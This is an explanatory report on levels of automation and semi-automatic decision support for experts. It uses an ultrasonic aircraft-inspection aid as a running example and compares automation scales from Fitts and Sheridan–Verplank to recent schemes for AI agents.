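# Levels of Automation and Semi-Automatic Decision Support for Experts

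## What is semi-automatic decision support, and what is it meant to do for an expert?

Semi-automatic decision support is software that does part of an expert's judgement task and leaves the rest to the expert. Such programs mark suspicious spots on an X-ray for a radiologist, propose a diagnosis to a physician, or direct an inspector to doubtful areas of an aircraft part. Air traffic control planners were writing about the idea by 1951, and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have since examined it in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. The software is meant to help the expert reach a better judgement than she would alone, or an equally good one in less time. An accurate program doesn't guarantee either result, because the expert still has to read its output, decide whether to believe it and combine it with what she knows.

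Engineers and physicians call software that supports an expert's judgement a tool, an assistant or a decision support system. This report uses *aid* for any such software or model. A task is *semi-automatic* when the aid does some of the steps and a person does or approves the others. *Augmentation* means using an aid to improve a judgement that an expert still makes. A task can be semi-automatic without augmentation. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) used "semi-automatic" almost as an insult, for systems that "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal" and left people with whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate.

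An expert here is someone who could do the whole task without the aid and is responsible for the result. Most laboratory studies of automation use other people. Some recruit students, who learn an invented task in an hour or so and have little at stake in it. Others study operators, who watch a running process, such as a power plant, and step in when something goes wrong, though some people, such as airline pilots, are both operators and experts. An expert can check the aid's output against her own judgment in a way a student mostly can't, so she may catch an error that a student would miss, but she may also reject good advice. Experience also doesn't prevent every kind of mistake. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, name two habits behind many wrong diagnoses: anchoring, which is sticking to a first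 impression despite later evidence, and premature closure, which is reaching a conclusion before there is enough evidence. Both seem to be more common among experts. Findings about students should therefore be applied to experts only with care.

### An inspector and a wing cover

Aircraft inspection illustrates these terms. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) describes how the aerospace industry now checks parts such as the wing cover of a midsize airliner. A robot moves a probe over the part, and the probe sends high-frequency sound into the material and records the echoes. Scanning the whole cover takes about 40 minutes. Software filters the signal and removes the stretches of time that hold no useful echo, a step called gating.

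The inspector then starts with the C-scan, a map of the part seen from above, on which brightness shows the strength of the echo from each point. Where an echo exceeds the limits in the industry's guidelines, she opens the B-scans, which are side views, like slices through the part. She measures the flaw, works out what kind it is and enters it in the certification report. Reviewing a clean part takes about as long as scanning it. Defects or artefacts in the data add an hour or more.

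The inspector's judgement depends partly on knowledge that no single image contains. The largest delamination (a separation of the material's layers) that the guidelines allow ranges from 60 to 500 square millimetres, depending on where it is on the aircraft. Inspectors recognise porosity, a scattering of tiny voids, mostly by a weaker echo from the part's back wall, but one of the models that Tunukovic and colleagues tested removes that echo before searching for defects.

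The same review could take several forms. Two of them are semi-automatic, and they leave the inspector with quite different jobs.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic, with marks | Semi-automatic, by exception | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the part | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Searching the data | Inspector | Aid marks suspect areas; inspector still reviews everything | Two models search separately | One model |
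| Deciding what is a defect | Inspector | Inspector | Models where they agree; inspector where they disagree | The model |
| Inspector's workload, as Tunukovic and colleagues rate it | Very high | Very high | Medium | None |

Even the manual version includes a robot, but the industry has mostly not yet automated the reading of the data. Tunukovic and colleagues give two main reasons: inspectors and regulators do not trust the models, and it is hard to see why a model reached its answer.

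### Who should do what

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines *function allocation*. The best-known guide to it is a list of eleven statements comparing people with machines, from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact from a large store, reasoning from cases to a rule, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at fast, strong and smooth responses, routine repetition, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate each function that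 machines do better and leave the rest to people.

Under this rule, the robot scans the wing cover and the inspector reads the scans, which is roughly how the industry splits the work today. De Winter and Dodou defend the list because it is simple and describes fairly well what engineers go on to automate. The report's contributors were more cautious than many of their readers. They wrote of "present-day machines" and added that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

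Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers. In 1957 he kept a log of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech in noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable and then a few seconds seeing the answer. One man's log of himself is thin evidence, as he said, but it suggests that the machine should take over the searching, calculating and plotting that surround a judgement, quickly enough for the person to think along with it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the very rare cases. Licklider did not expect this arrangement to last for ever. He conceded that machines might in time surpass the brain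 at most of its work, and thought the partnership could last 10 or 500 years before that.

The Fitts list and Licklider both assign pattern recognition mainly to people. The Fitts list does so explicitly, while Licklider let the computer help with diagnosis and pattern-matching but gave it a "clearly secondary status" there. An aid that finds defects in a scan therefore takes over a step that both assigned mainly to people. The comparison of human and machine abilities behind both schemes goes out of date, so those abilities have to be measured again.

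### Why a better machine may not mean better work

Even an up-to-date list faces a more serious objection. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (the first half stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that giving a step to a machine does more than replace the person who did it. It changes the work that remains, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can work together.

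The wing cover example supports them, at least in theory. Under review by exception, the inspector resolves disagreements between two programs, one small area at a time, instead of searching the part herself. To do that well, she needs to know where each program tends to go wrong, a skill that isn't on any list of her old strengths. Tunukovic and colleagues note that inspectors have had no training in adjusting such models.

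Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, retell a study by Cook and Woods that shows the same thing in the operating theatre. Anaesthetic teams received a new system for monitoring patients on a heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to rearrange the display before each operation: technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and called up the right window. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up again every time. The new system had created a job that its designers had not planned. Bainbridge (1983) had made the general point two decades before Dekker and Woods, arguing in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can enlarge the problems with the human operator that it was meant to remove.

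De Winter and Dodou reply that the Fitts report anticipated much of this, since it warned against assuming that people can watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. They also complain that theories of partnership are hard to refute and never specify whether an engineer should automate a given function. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the list a good guide to design, because the list compares person and machine one function at a time, and the objection to it concerns what happens when they work together. In 1962, Fitts himself called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". More recent writers treat allocation as a choice among trade-offs, including trust and the design of the job left to the person, as *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) recounts.

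### Replacing the expert or augmenting her

Advocates of replacing the expert can point out that inspectors tire and that two of them may read the same scan differently. In one comparison that Tunukovic and colleagues cite, a model found every defect, while three inspectors raised more false calls. In their own trial, a system in which a third model settled disagreements between two others found all 36 defects in two test panels, raised no false alarms and took at most about a minute and a half per panel. If a model is more accurate than the expert, her corrections may only add errors.

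The case for augmentation starts with the knowledge a model lacks. The 36 defects were plastic inserts of known size that the makers had placed in the panels, and they did not include naturally occurring porosity. An inspector trained in the physics of sound may recognise a flaw that resembles nothing in a model's training data. In a medical example from Sokol and colleagues, a recovering patient and a worsening one may have the same measurements at a given moment. A model given only those measurements will produce the same forecast for both, but the physician knows which patient is recovering. Sokol and colleagues add that most so-called decision support does not support anything, because it gives the physician a finished conclusion that competes with her own.

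If the first case is right, the expert's part in the decision adds little or does harm, whereas if the second is right, the expert and the aid together make fewer serious errors than the model alone. The answer may vary by task, and many studies have tested the question by comparing experts with formulas.

### Hits, misses and the state of the inspector

To compare them one has to count errors, and errors come in two kinds. If a defect is present and the judge reports it, that is a *hit*; if the judge passes over it, a *miss*. A report of a defect where the material is sound is a *false alarm*. One model in the trial by Tunukovic and colleagues is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce slices of flawless material and marks any slice that it reproduces badly. On a panel with 24 defects it scored 22 hits, 2 misses and 5 false alarms. The hit rate is

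22 / (22 + 2) ≈ 92 per cent,

and of the 27 marks that an inspector would have to check, 22, or 81 per cent, were real. Both misses lay close to the back wall, where the echo of the defect almost merged with the echo of the wall.

The autoencoder marks a slice when its error is more than 1.5 times the median error. A lower threshold would catch fainter defects but raise more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A part with a missed defect may be flown, while a false alarm takes up the inspector's time and, if nobody corrects it, may lead to a good part being rejected.

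Such counts can describe the aid alone, the expert alone or the two together, and a good score for one does not guarantee a good score for the others. If the inspector dismisses a correct mark, the pair misses a defect that the aid found. In the version with two models, the models disagreed about nine areas of the same panel, of which two were real defects and seven were false alarms. Tunukovic and colleagues report no misses for this version, but they assume that the inspector finds both defects among the nine, and the trial included no inspectors. A defect that both models missed would cause no disagreement, so the inspector would see it only by choosing to check areas that the system had already passed.

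*Workload* is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it or by seeing how well they manage a second task at the same time. The workload ratings in the table above are the team's own estimates, and they are no lower for an aid that only marks suspect areas, because the inspector still goes through all the data. Tunukovic and colleagues also warn that more complex systems are likely to increase staff's mental workload, so less searching does not necessarily mean less effort.

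*Situation awareness* is knowing the current state of the thing one is watching, what that state means and what will happen next. The Fitts report described the idea without using the term. It argued that a controller who must take over in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic picture for a short time beforehand. For the inspector, situation awareness means knowing which areas of the cover gave unusual echoes, whether a flaw of that size matters in that place, and what it may do in service. The inspector also needs to know how good the scan is. In the second test panel, the autoencoder missed a defect because two neighbouring passes of the probe did not overlap enough to capture all of it. An inspector who sees only the areas of disagreement could sign off a panel without knowing that the robot had scanned part of it badly, whereas reading the entire scan gives a chance to notice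 such a gap wherever it occurs.

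## How are levels of automation described?

A *level of automation* is a grade for how much of a task a machine does, from nothing to everything. Engineers have drawn up scales of these levels to distinguish arrangements such as a program that marks a scan for an inspector and a system that calls the inspector in only where two programs disagree. The scales grade different tasks, so the same aid can be at the bottom of one scale and in the middle of another.

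### Ten levels for choosing an action

The most widely cited scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and the vehicles' arms and sensors. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the idea, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version most readers know, which is from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

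| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Picks one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Picks one |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows it or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time | Can veto it before the time runs out |
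| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reads the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asks, if she thinks of it |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Reads whatever report comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Almost every row concerns the same step in the work, choosing and approving an action. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 in whether it needs the person's approval or acts unless the person objects, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person is told afterwards. The list does not cover how the computer gathers or interprets its information.

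The list is hard to apply to the kind of aid that experts use. One example is the aid that marks suspect areas on the wing cover and leaves the verdict to the inspector. It is at level 1 on a strict reading, the same as no aid at all, because it proposes no decision. On a looser reading, each mark is a suggestion ("this is a defect"), which makes it level 4. The list has no rule for choosing between these readings, and neither level reflects that the aid has already processed the whole data set and changed where the inspector looks first.

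### Four functions on one ladder

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, presented a scheme that divides the work more finely. They had in mind pilots, air traffic controllers, operators of remote machinery and people who run advanced factories, all of whom pursue several goals under time pressure. These jobs share four functions: *monitoring* (scanning displays to see what state the system is in), *generating* (thinking up options), *selecting* (deciding on one) and *implementing* (carrying it out). The person, the computer or both can perform each function.

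| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
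| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Kaber and Endsley wanted the middle rows to give designers an alternative to automating everything they can and leaving the operator to watch. They argued that a person who only watches loses track of the system and is slow to step in when something goes wrong.

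The level names can mislead. In this table, "decision support" means that the person and the computer both generate options, the person picks one and the computer carries it out. An aid that marks a scan for an inspector does much less, and no row describes it. The aid and the inspector both monitor, and the inspector does everything else, but the computer in the table first shares the monitoring at level 2, where it also shares the implementing. Each of the four functions can be assigned to the person, the computer or both, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the table includes ten. Kaber and Endsley chose ten that suit fast-moving control tasks, where having the computer help carry out actions is an obvious first step, and reading a scan isn't that sort of task.

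The ladder also has no row in which the computer alone chooses an action and a person carries it out, though some people do work this way. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) analysed a telephone survey of German employees about how often technology gave them instructions, such as what to do next. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average was about 2.3 for computers and 2.2 for machines. Employees who received more instructions from computers also reported less freedom to organise their work and more repetition of the same steps. Niehaus and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of automation at work takes over decisions and leaves the physical action to people. Averages this close to "never" don't show that the arrangement is typical, and an instruction about the next step may involve very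 little judgement. The survey does show that automation can take over some decisions before it takes over the physical work.

The word "both" causes a different problem, because its effects don't necessarily lie between those of "person" and "computer", even though it sits between them in the table. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested the levels on thirty people in a simulated control task. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Sharing a function seems to add work, such as reading the other party's proposals and comparing them, so a person who shares a function may have more to do than one who performs all of it.

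### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single scale with four *stages of automation*: the system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision or action, and carries the action out. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a description of a system consists of four levels.

The four stages roughly match the functions in Kaber and Endsley's table, but the four-stage model splits monitoring into acquisition and analysis, and merges generating and selecting into one stage. The split is helpful because most experts' aids operate in those first two stages. For example, the model can represent radiology software that does a great deal of analysis but leaves treatment entirely to the physician.

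Parasuraman and colleagues had also accounted for part of the objection that Dekker and Woods raised two years later. They wrote that automation changes what people do and can add new coordination work. They therefore made its effects on human performance the main criterion for judging a level of automation, ahead of the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

The model has no fixed rungs. For choosing an action, one can borrow the ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank, but a grade such as "medium" for analysis means little until somebody defines it. For the wing cover, five grades will do:

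- 0: the person does the whole stage;
- 1: the machine does a small part of it;
- 2: the machine does a large part, and a person does or checks the rest;
- 3: the machine does nearly all of it, and a person sets it up or deals with exceptions;
- 4: the machine does everything.

### A profile for the ultrasonic aid

In Tunukovic and colleagues' trial rig, a robot arm rolls a liquid-filled tyre, with the probe inside it, over the part. A force sensor measures how hard the tyre is pressing, and the controller uses this to adjust the robot's position and keep good contact, since a pocket of air would swamp the signal. The system records a set of echoes every 0.8 millimetres. People choose the settings and prepare the part, so acquisition gets a 3.

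Software then prepares the data, and a model marks the slices that look abnormal. In the version with marks only, the inspector still reads all the data, so analysis gets a 2. She decides herself whether an area contains a defect, which inspectors call *sentencing*, and she also writes the certification report.

| Stage | What the machine does | What the inspector does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
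| Acquiring information | Moves the probe and records the echoes | Nothing during the scan | 3 |
| Analysing it | Cleans the data and marks suspect areas | Reads all the data, with or without marks | 2 |
| Choosing an action | Nothing | Sentences every area | 0 |
| Carrying it out | Nothing | Writes the report | 0 |

The profile is (3, 2, 0, 0). Tunukovic and colleagues describe a version with a single model, in which the software accepts any mark whose confidence score is above a set threshold and passes the others to a person. The robot and the model are the same. If the inspector still writes the report, only the third stage changes, and the profile becomes (3, 2, 2, 0).

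Her day changes much more than the one-digit difference suggests. She reviews the whole part with the first profile, but opens a list of doubtful marks with the second. On the test panel where the autoencoder raised 27 marks, the first profile would have her judge all 27 and search the rest of the panel. With the second, if the software were confident of, say, 20 of them, she would judge the other 7.

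The consequences of each error change too. In the first arrangement, a false alarm from the aid does harm only if the inspector agrees with it, whereas in the second, a high-confidence false alarm goes into the report as a defect. As under review by exception, no one is given the defects that the software misses to check. Tunukovic and colleagues want the inspector to be able to audit the software's decisions and take over at any time, but she now has to decide to do an audit, probably while other parts are waiting.

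The change has also unintentionally affected the analysis stage, because stages that look independent on paper depend on each other when one person divides her attention between them. The model analyses as much as before, but the inspector has stopped reading the unmarked areas, so the model's share of the analysis has gone up. The analysis grade should perhaps be 3. Requiring her to keep reading everything could hold it at 2, but then the automatic sentencing would save hardly any time.

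Automating the fourth stage instead would have left most of her job unchanged. Software that fills in the report from her verdicts gives the profile (3, 2, 0, 3). She still reads and sentences everything, but types less. Both changes increase the number of automated steps, but only the first stops her from seeing most of the part.

The line between analysis and choice is also not always sharp. Suppose the aid labels an area "delamination, 70 square millimetres" at a place on the aircraft where the guidelines allow at most 60. The aid has not formally made a decision, but unless the inspector doubts the measurement, she can defend only one. An aid can therefore come close to choosing the action even though its third grade is 0.

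### Why some systems cannot be ranked

Researchers who compare experiments use the *degree of automation* to rank systems from less automated to more automated. A higher level counts as a higher degree, and so does the same level at a later stage. For example, (3, 2, 2, 0) has a higher degree than (3, 2, 0, 0) because the third grade is higher and the others are the same. Other things being equal, an aid that does a medium amount of choosing has a higher degree than one that does a medium amount of analysing. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a higher degree predicts how well people perform.

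The order breaks down when one system has the later stage and the other the higher level. Picture two more aids for the wing cover, with the same robot and the same handwritten report:

- Aid X measures every suspect area, names the type of flaw and gives its confidence, but offers no verdict: (3, 4, 0, 0).
- Aid Y only draws rough outlines round suspect areas, but suggests a verdict for a few of them: (3, 1, 1, 0).

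Aid Y reaches a later stage than aid X, but X does far more at an earlier one. Ranking them requires deciding how much choice counts relative to analysis. Suppose each grade of analysis is worth one point and each grade of choice is worth *w* points. Leaving out the two stages on which the aids agree, X scores 4 and Y scores 1 + *w*. X is then the more automated if *w* = 2 (4 points to 3), but Y is if *w* = 4 (5 points to 4). The idea of a rank order doesn't determine which *w* is right.

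The sums can also mislead, because the grades only give an order. A 4 is more than a 1, but nobody has shown that it is four times as much, or that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. A ranking of X and Y by their sums would therefore depend on which numbers someone chose for the grades.

Kaber and Endsley's ladder ranks some systems above others that are more automated at a later function. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts to share in generating options but no longer does all of the implementing. From level 6 to level 7, it takes over generating options but no longer shares in selecting one. Both moves go up the ladder while shifting automation from a later function to an earlier one, so they lower the degree of automation if "both" is read as half automated. Two experiments can therefore both be described as comparing a "higher" level with a "lower" one, even though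 they changed automation in opposite directions. It is safer to write out each system's whole profile and compare two systems only when one is at least as automated as the other at every stage.

### Newer scales and what they grade

Several industries and research fields have since drawn up their own scales. The Society of Automotive Engineers defined six levels for cars, from 0 to 5. In 2022, Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for *non-destructive evaluation*, which means testing a part, such as an aircraft part, without damaging it. Their scale covers the whole process, from moving the sensor to interpreting the data. Tunukovic and colleagues redefined the five levels for interpretation alone. The marks-only aid is their level 1, review by exception is level 2, adding a third model that settles the disagreements is level 3, and a single model that decides everything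 is level 4. A factory with a robot scanner and an inspector who reads the scans unaided is therefore at level 0 on Tunukovic's scale, but is already beyond classical inspection on Cantero-Chinchilla's.

Tunukovic and colleagues also rate the risk at each level, from "low" at level 1 to "very high" at level 4, while at level 0 it depends on the operator. These ratings are the team's judgements, not measurements, but they imply different demands on the model. At level 1 the model should above all avoid misses, since a person will sort out the false alarms, while at level 3 the team would tolerate no misses.

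The European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines three levels in its concept paper on machine learning, the second issue of which appeared in 2024. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, level 2 covers teaming between human and AI, and level 3 covers advanced automation. Within level 1, the agency follows the four-stage model in separating support for acquiring and analysing information (1A) from support for choosing an action (1B). It focuses mainly on authority, meaning how much control the user keeps over the system's decisions.

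The American Medical Association defines three classes of program in an appendix to the code book that American physicians use to describe their services. An *assistive* program detects relevant data. An *augmentative* program analyses or measures the data in a clinically useful way. A physician has to interpret and report on the output of both. An *autonomous* program interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time. The association's term "augmentative" is much narrower than the general idea of augmentation, because an assistive program can also improve a physician's judgement.

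Volk and Abolhasani (2024) classify laboratories that plan and run their own experiments by how much of the experimental cycle depends on a person. In a *piecewise* laboratory, a person transfers the results to the planning software and the next set of conditions back to the apparatus. In a *semi-closed loop*, the software and apparatus communicate directly, but a person still does some step, such as a measurement. A *closed loop* runs without human help. A fourth class, the *self-motivated* laboratory, would set its own scientific aims.

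Two recent scales define levels by a person's involvement in the work of an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025) proposes a Human Agency Scale from H1, where the agent handles the task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles for the user. An operator directs the agent, a collaborator shares the work with it, a consultant answers its questions, an approver responds when a step is risky or blocked, and an observer watches and can stop it.

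| Scheme | What it grades | Classes, from least to most automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues | The whole inspection process | 0 classical, 1 operator assistance, 2 partial, 3 operational, 4 full automation |
| Tunukovic and colleagues | Interpretation of the scan data | 0 to 4, under nearly the same names |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency | Kind of support and who has authority | 1 assistance, 2 teaming, 3 advanced automation |
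| American Medical Association | The program's output and the physician's part in it | Assistive, augmentative, autonomous |
| Volk and Abolhasani | The person's part in the experimental cycle | Piecewise, semi-closed loop, closed loop, self-motivated |
| Shao and colleagues | How much human involvement a task needs | H5, H4, H3, H2, H1 |
| Feng and colleagues | The role of the user | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer |

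A level number can therefore be interpreted only if its scale is named. The ultrasonic aid that only marks areas is at level 1 on the scale of Tunukovic and colleagues and would probably be at 1A on the aviation agency's scale. In medicine, a similar program would be classed as assistive, or as augmentative if it also measured the flaws, although the physician's duties would be the same in both cases. The Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction, so its level 1 means that no person is involved.

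The Human Agency Scale also differs in that it grades tasks as respondents imagine them, whereas a robot scanner's level of automation does not depend on anyone's opinion. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much collaboration with an AI system a task would need for the work to be effective, and asked AI experts what was feasible at the time. The middle level, H3, was the most commonly desired in 45.2 per cent of the occupations.

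That result is easy to over-interpret. Shao and colleagues define H3 as an equal partnership that outperforms either party alone, a claim about results that a designer would have to test. The questionnaire described it to workers as "moderate collaboration needed", so a worker who chose it was saying how she would like to work, and did not necessarily believe that the pair would outperform the better of its members. The experts agreed only moderately on which level was feasible, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If specialists with a written definition differ that much, a level quoted on its own in a product brochure or policy document deserves some suspicion.

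### Objections to levels, and replies

Sheridan remarked of his own list in 2000 that, "surprisingly, the level descriptions as published have been taken more seriously than were expected", as Shneiderman (2020) recounts in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. One complaint was that the levels don't help anyone design a system. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that they were never meant to in the original report. That is a fair defense of the report, but others later did use the levels as a plan. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found the levels attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for deciding what to develop next.

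David Kaber, who helped build the ten-level scale, later criticized this approach. In a 2018 article, he argued that frameworks of types and levels rest on assumptions about how people will perform, and that researchers have too little evidence for many of them. His concern is partly supported by the finding that performance can be worse when a human and a computer generate options together than when either does it alone, which means that sharing the task is not always a safe compromise.

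Christopher Wickens, one of the three who proposed the four stages, answered that year in defence of stages and levels. He argued that a scheme simple enough to apply to very different systems lets researchers pool their results, which they could not do if every system had its own vocabulary. In support, he could cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that he and his colleagues had carried out. According to Niehaus and colleagues, it found that automation improved performance and lowered workload as long as the system worked properly. If the pooled pattern is sound, the categories correspond to something real. But a pattern across laboratory tasks is an average, and the two wing-cover systems, which differ by one digit, show how much can vary within a category. Wickens's answer therefore supports using levels to summarise research more strongly than using them to design a particular aid.

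Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich would drop levels as a design tool and instead map *interdependence*, or how the person and the machine rely on each other. The designer breaks the job into small steps and asks, for each one, how well the machine could do it, how well the person could, and how either could help the other. From the answers to the last question, the designer derives requirements for what each must be able to see, predict and direct in the other's work. For the wing cover, a few rows of the resulting table might look like this, using the weaknesses found in the trial by Tunukovic and colleagues.

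| Step | Aid alone | Inspector alone | How one could help the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a defect close to the back wall | Unreliable | Can search the side views | Aid shows where it has cut data away; inspector searches there |
| Recognising porosity | Fails if it has removed the back-wall echo | Looks for a weaker echo from the back wall | Aid keeps the removed echo and displays it on request |
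| Noticing a gap between two passes of the probe | May miss a defect there | May see it if she reads the whole scan | Robot's record of its positions shows where coverage is thin |

The best argument for the method is that we could not derive any of these requirements from knowing that the aid is at level 1 or level 2. However, the map takes much longer to draw, somebody has to redraw it when the model changes, and it offers nothing short enough for a regulator to write into a rule. Levels and maps also serve different needs. A regulator sorting hundreds of products can start with a class, but the team building one of them still has to know about the back wall.

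Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He blames it on one-dimensional scales, such as Sheridan and Verplank's list and the levels for self-driving cars, and proposes treating automation and control as separate dimensions. An airbag has high automation and low control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano has high control and low automation, which is how people like it, and a mousetrap has little of either. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he thinks designers should aim for a high degree of both, as with a surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer cuts than she could by hand. He also rejects the language of partnership that Johnson and his co-authors favour, because he thinks computers should support people and are not their teammates.

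Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX system that could act on a single sensor's reading. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots had no training in overriding it. To illustrate excessive human control, he points to the interlocks that stop a pilot from reversing the engines' thrust before the aircraft is on the ground.

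The four-stage model already allows part of what Shneiderman wants. A profile such as (3, 4, 0, 0) combines extensive automation with a person who makes every decision. Shneiderman acknowledges the stages but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues offer little support for that reading, since they treat the right level for each function as an open choice that depends on how people perform. Shneiderman's criticism applies better to how others use levels. For example, although Tunukovic and colleagues are careful about the risks, they call their level 4 an "idealised long-term goal".

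Shneiderman's second dimension also captures differences in control that a profile leaves out. Imagine two aids with the profile (3, 2, 0, 0). One only presents its marks. The other also lets the inspector move the threshold above which a slice counts as abnormal, look at the model's intermediate results, and run it again on a corner of the part that worries her. The second aid gives the inspector more control, but Shneiderman doesn't supply a way to measure it. His axes have no units, so it is hard to say how much control a movable threshold adds, or whether it adds any for an inspector who hasn't been taught to use it.

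## Does a higher degree of automation make failures worse?

A higher degree of automation often makes failures worse in laboratory tasks, at least when the aid stops working and people who relied on it have to carry on alone. The evidence is much less clear for experts doing their own work. Few of the experiments tested experts, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the main one that did.

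Researchers call the predicted pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a higher degree of automation improves the joint performance of person and aid and lowers the person's workload while the aid works as intended, but performance drops further when the aid fails. Their example is an aid that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. The more the aid does, the faster and more accurately the surgeon should work when it is right, and the worse she should do when it is wrong.

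The saying can mean that people with a more automated aid lose more performance when it fails, or that they then perform worse than people who had a less automated one. Suppose inspectors find 80 per cent of defects with a modest aid and 95 per cent with a highly automated one, and both groups find 60 per cent after their aid breaks down. The second group's rate drops by 35 points and the first's by 20, but both groups now perform equally well. Someone worried about accidents would mainly want to know whether the second group then finds *fewer* defects than the first. Testing that stronger claim means comparing the groups' return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task once the aid has gone.

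### The proposed cause

The usual explanation is loss of situation awareness. When an aid does more, the person using it turns to other work, which is often the reason for having the aid. She then looks at the process less often, so when the aid fails she has to work out what state the process is in before she can act. She may also have lost track of the aid itself, such as which mode it is in.

Memory may also play a part. People remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. An operator has to think about the state of the plant to choose an action, but may not do so when watching a computer choose.

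Suppose the ultrasonic aid crashes halfway through the inspection of a wing cover. If the aid only marks suspect areas, the inspector has read every scan so far, so she knows what undamaged material looks like in this part and where the echoes were odd. If the aid has been accepting its own high-confidence marks, she has seen only the doubtful ones and must read the remaining scans without that background.

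If the explanation is right, choosing a degree of automation is a kind of bet. Let *G* be what the higher degree gains on a job where the aid works, *L* the extra loss on a job where it fails, and *p* the probability of failure. The higher degree pays off on average if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If a failure loses 50 times what a normal job gains, *p* has to be below about 2 per cent. To use the rule, a designer needs to know the sizes of *G* and *L*.

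### Eighteen experiments, pooled by rank

Wickens's group tested the idea in 2014, in the meta-analysis that he later cited in defence of levels. Each of its 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as process control, flying and air traffic control. The original reports rarely gave effect sizes, so the group ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by result. Two conditions got the same rank for result if their results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The group used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

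To see how tau works, take three versions of the ultrasonic aid, A, B and C, in rising degree of automation. They form three pairs: A and B, A and C, B and C. A pair agrees with the prediction of improvement if inspectors do better with the more automated version, and disagrees if they do worse. When there are no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / number of pairs.

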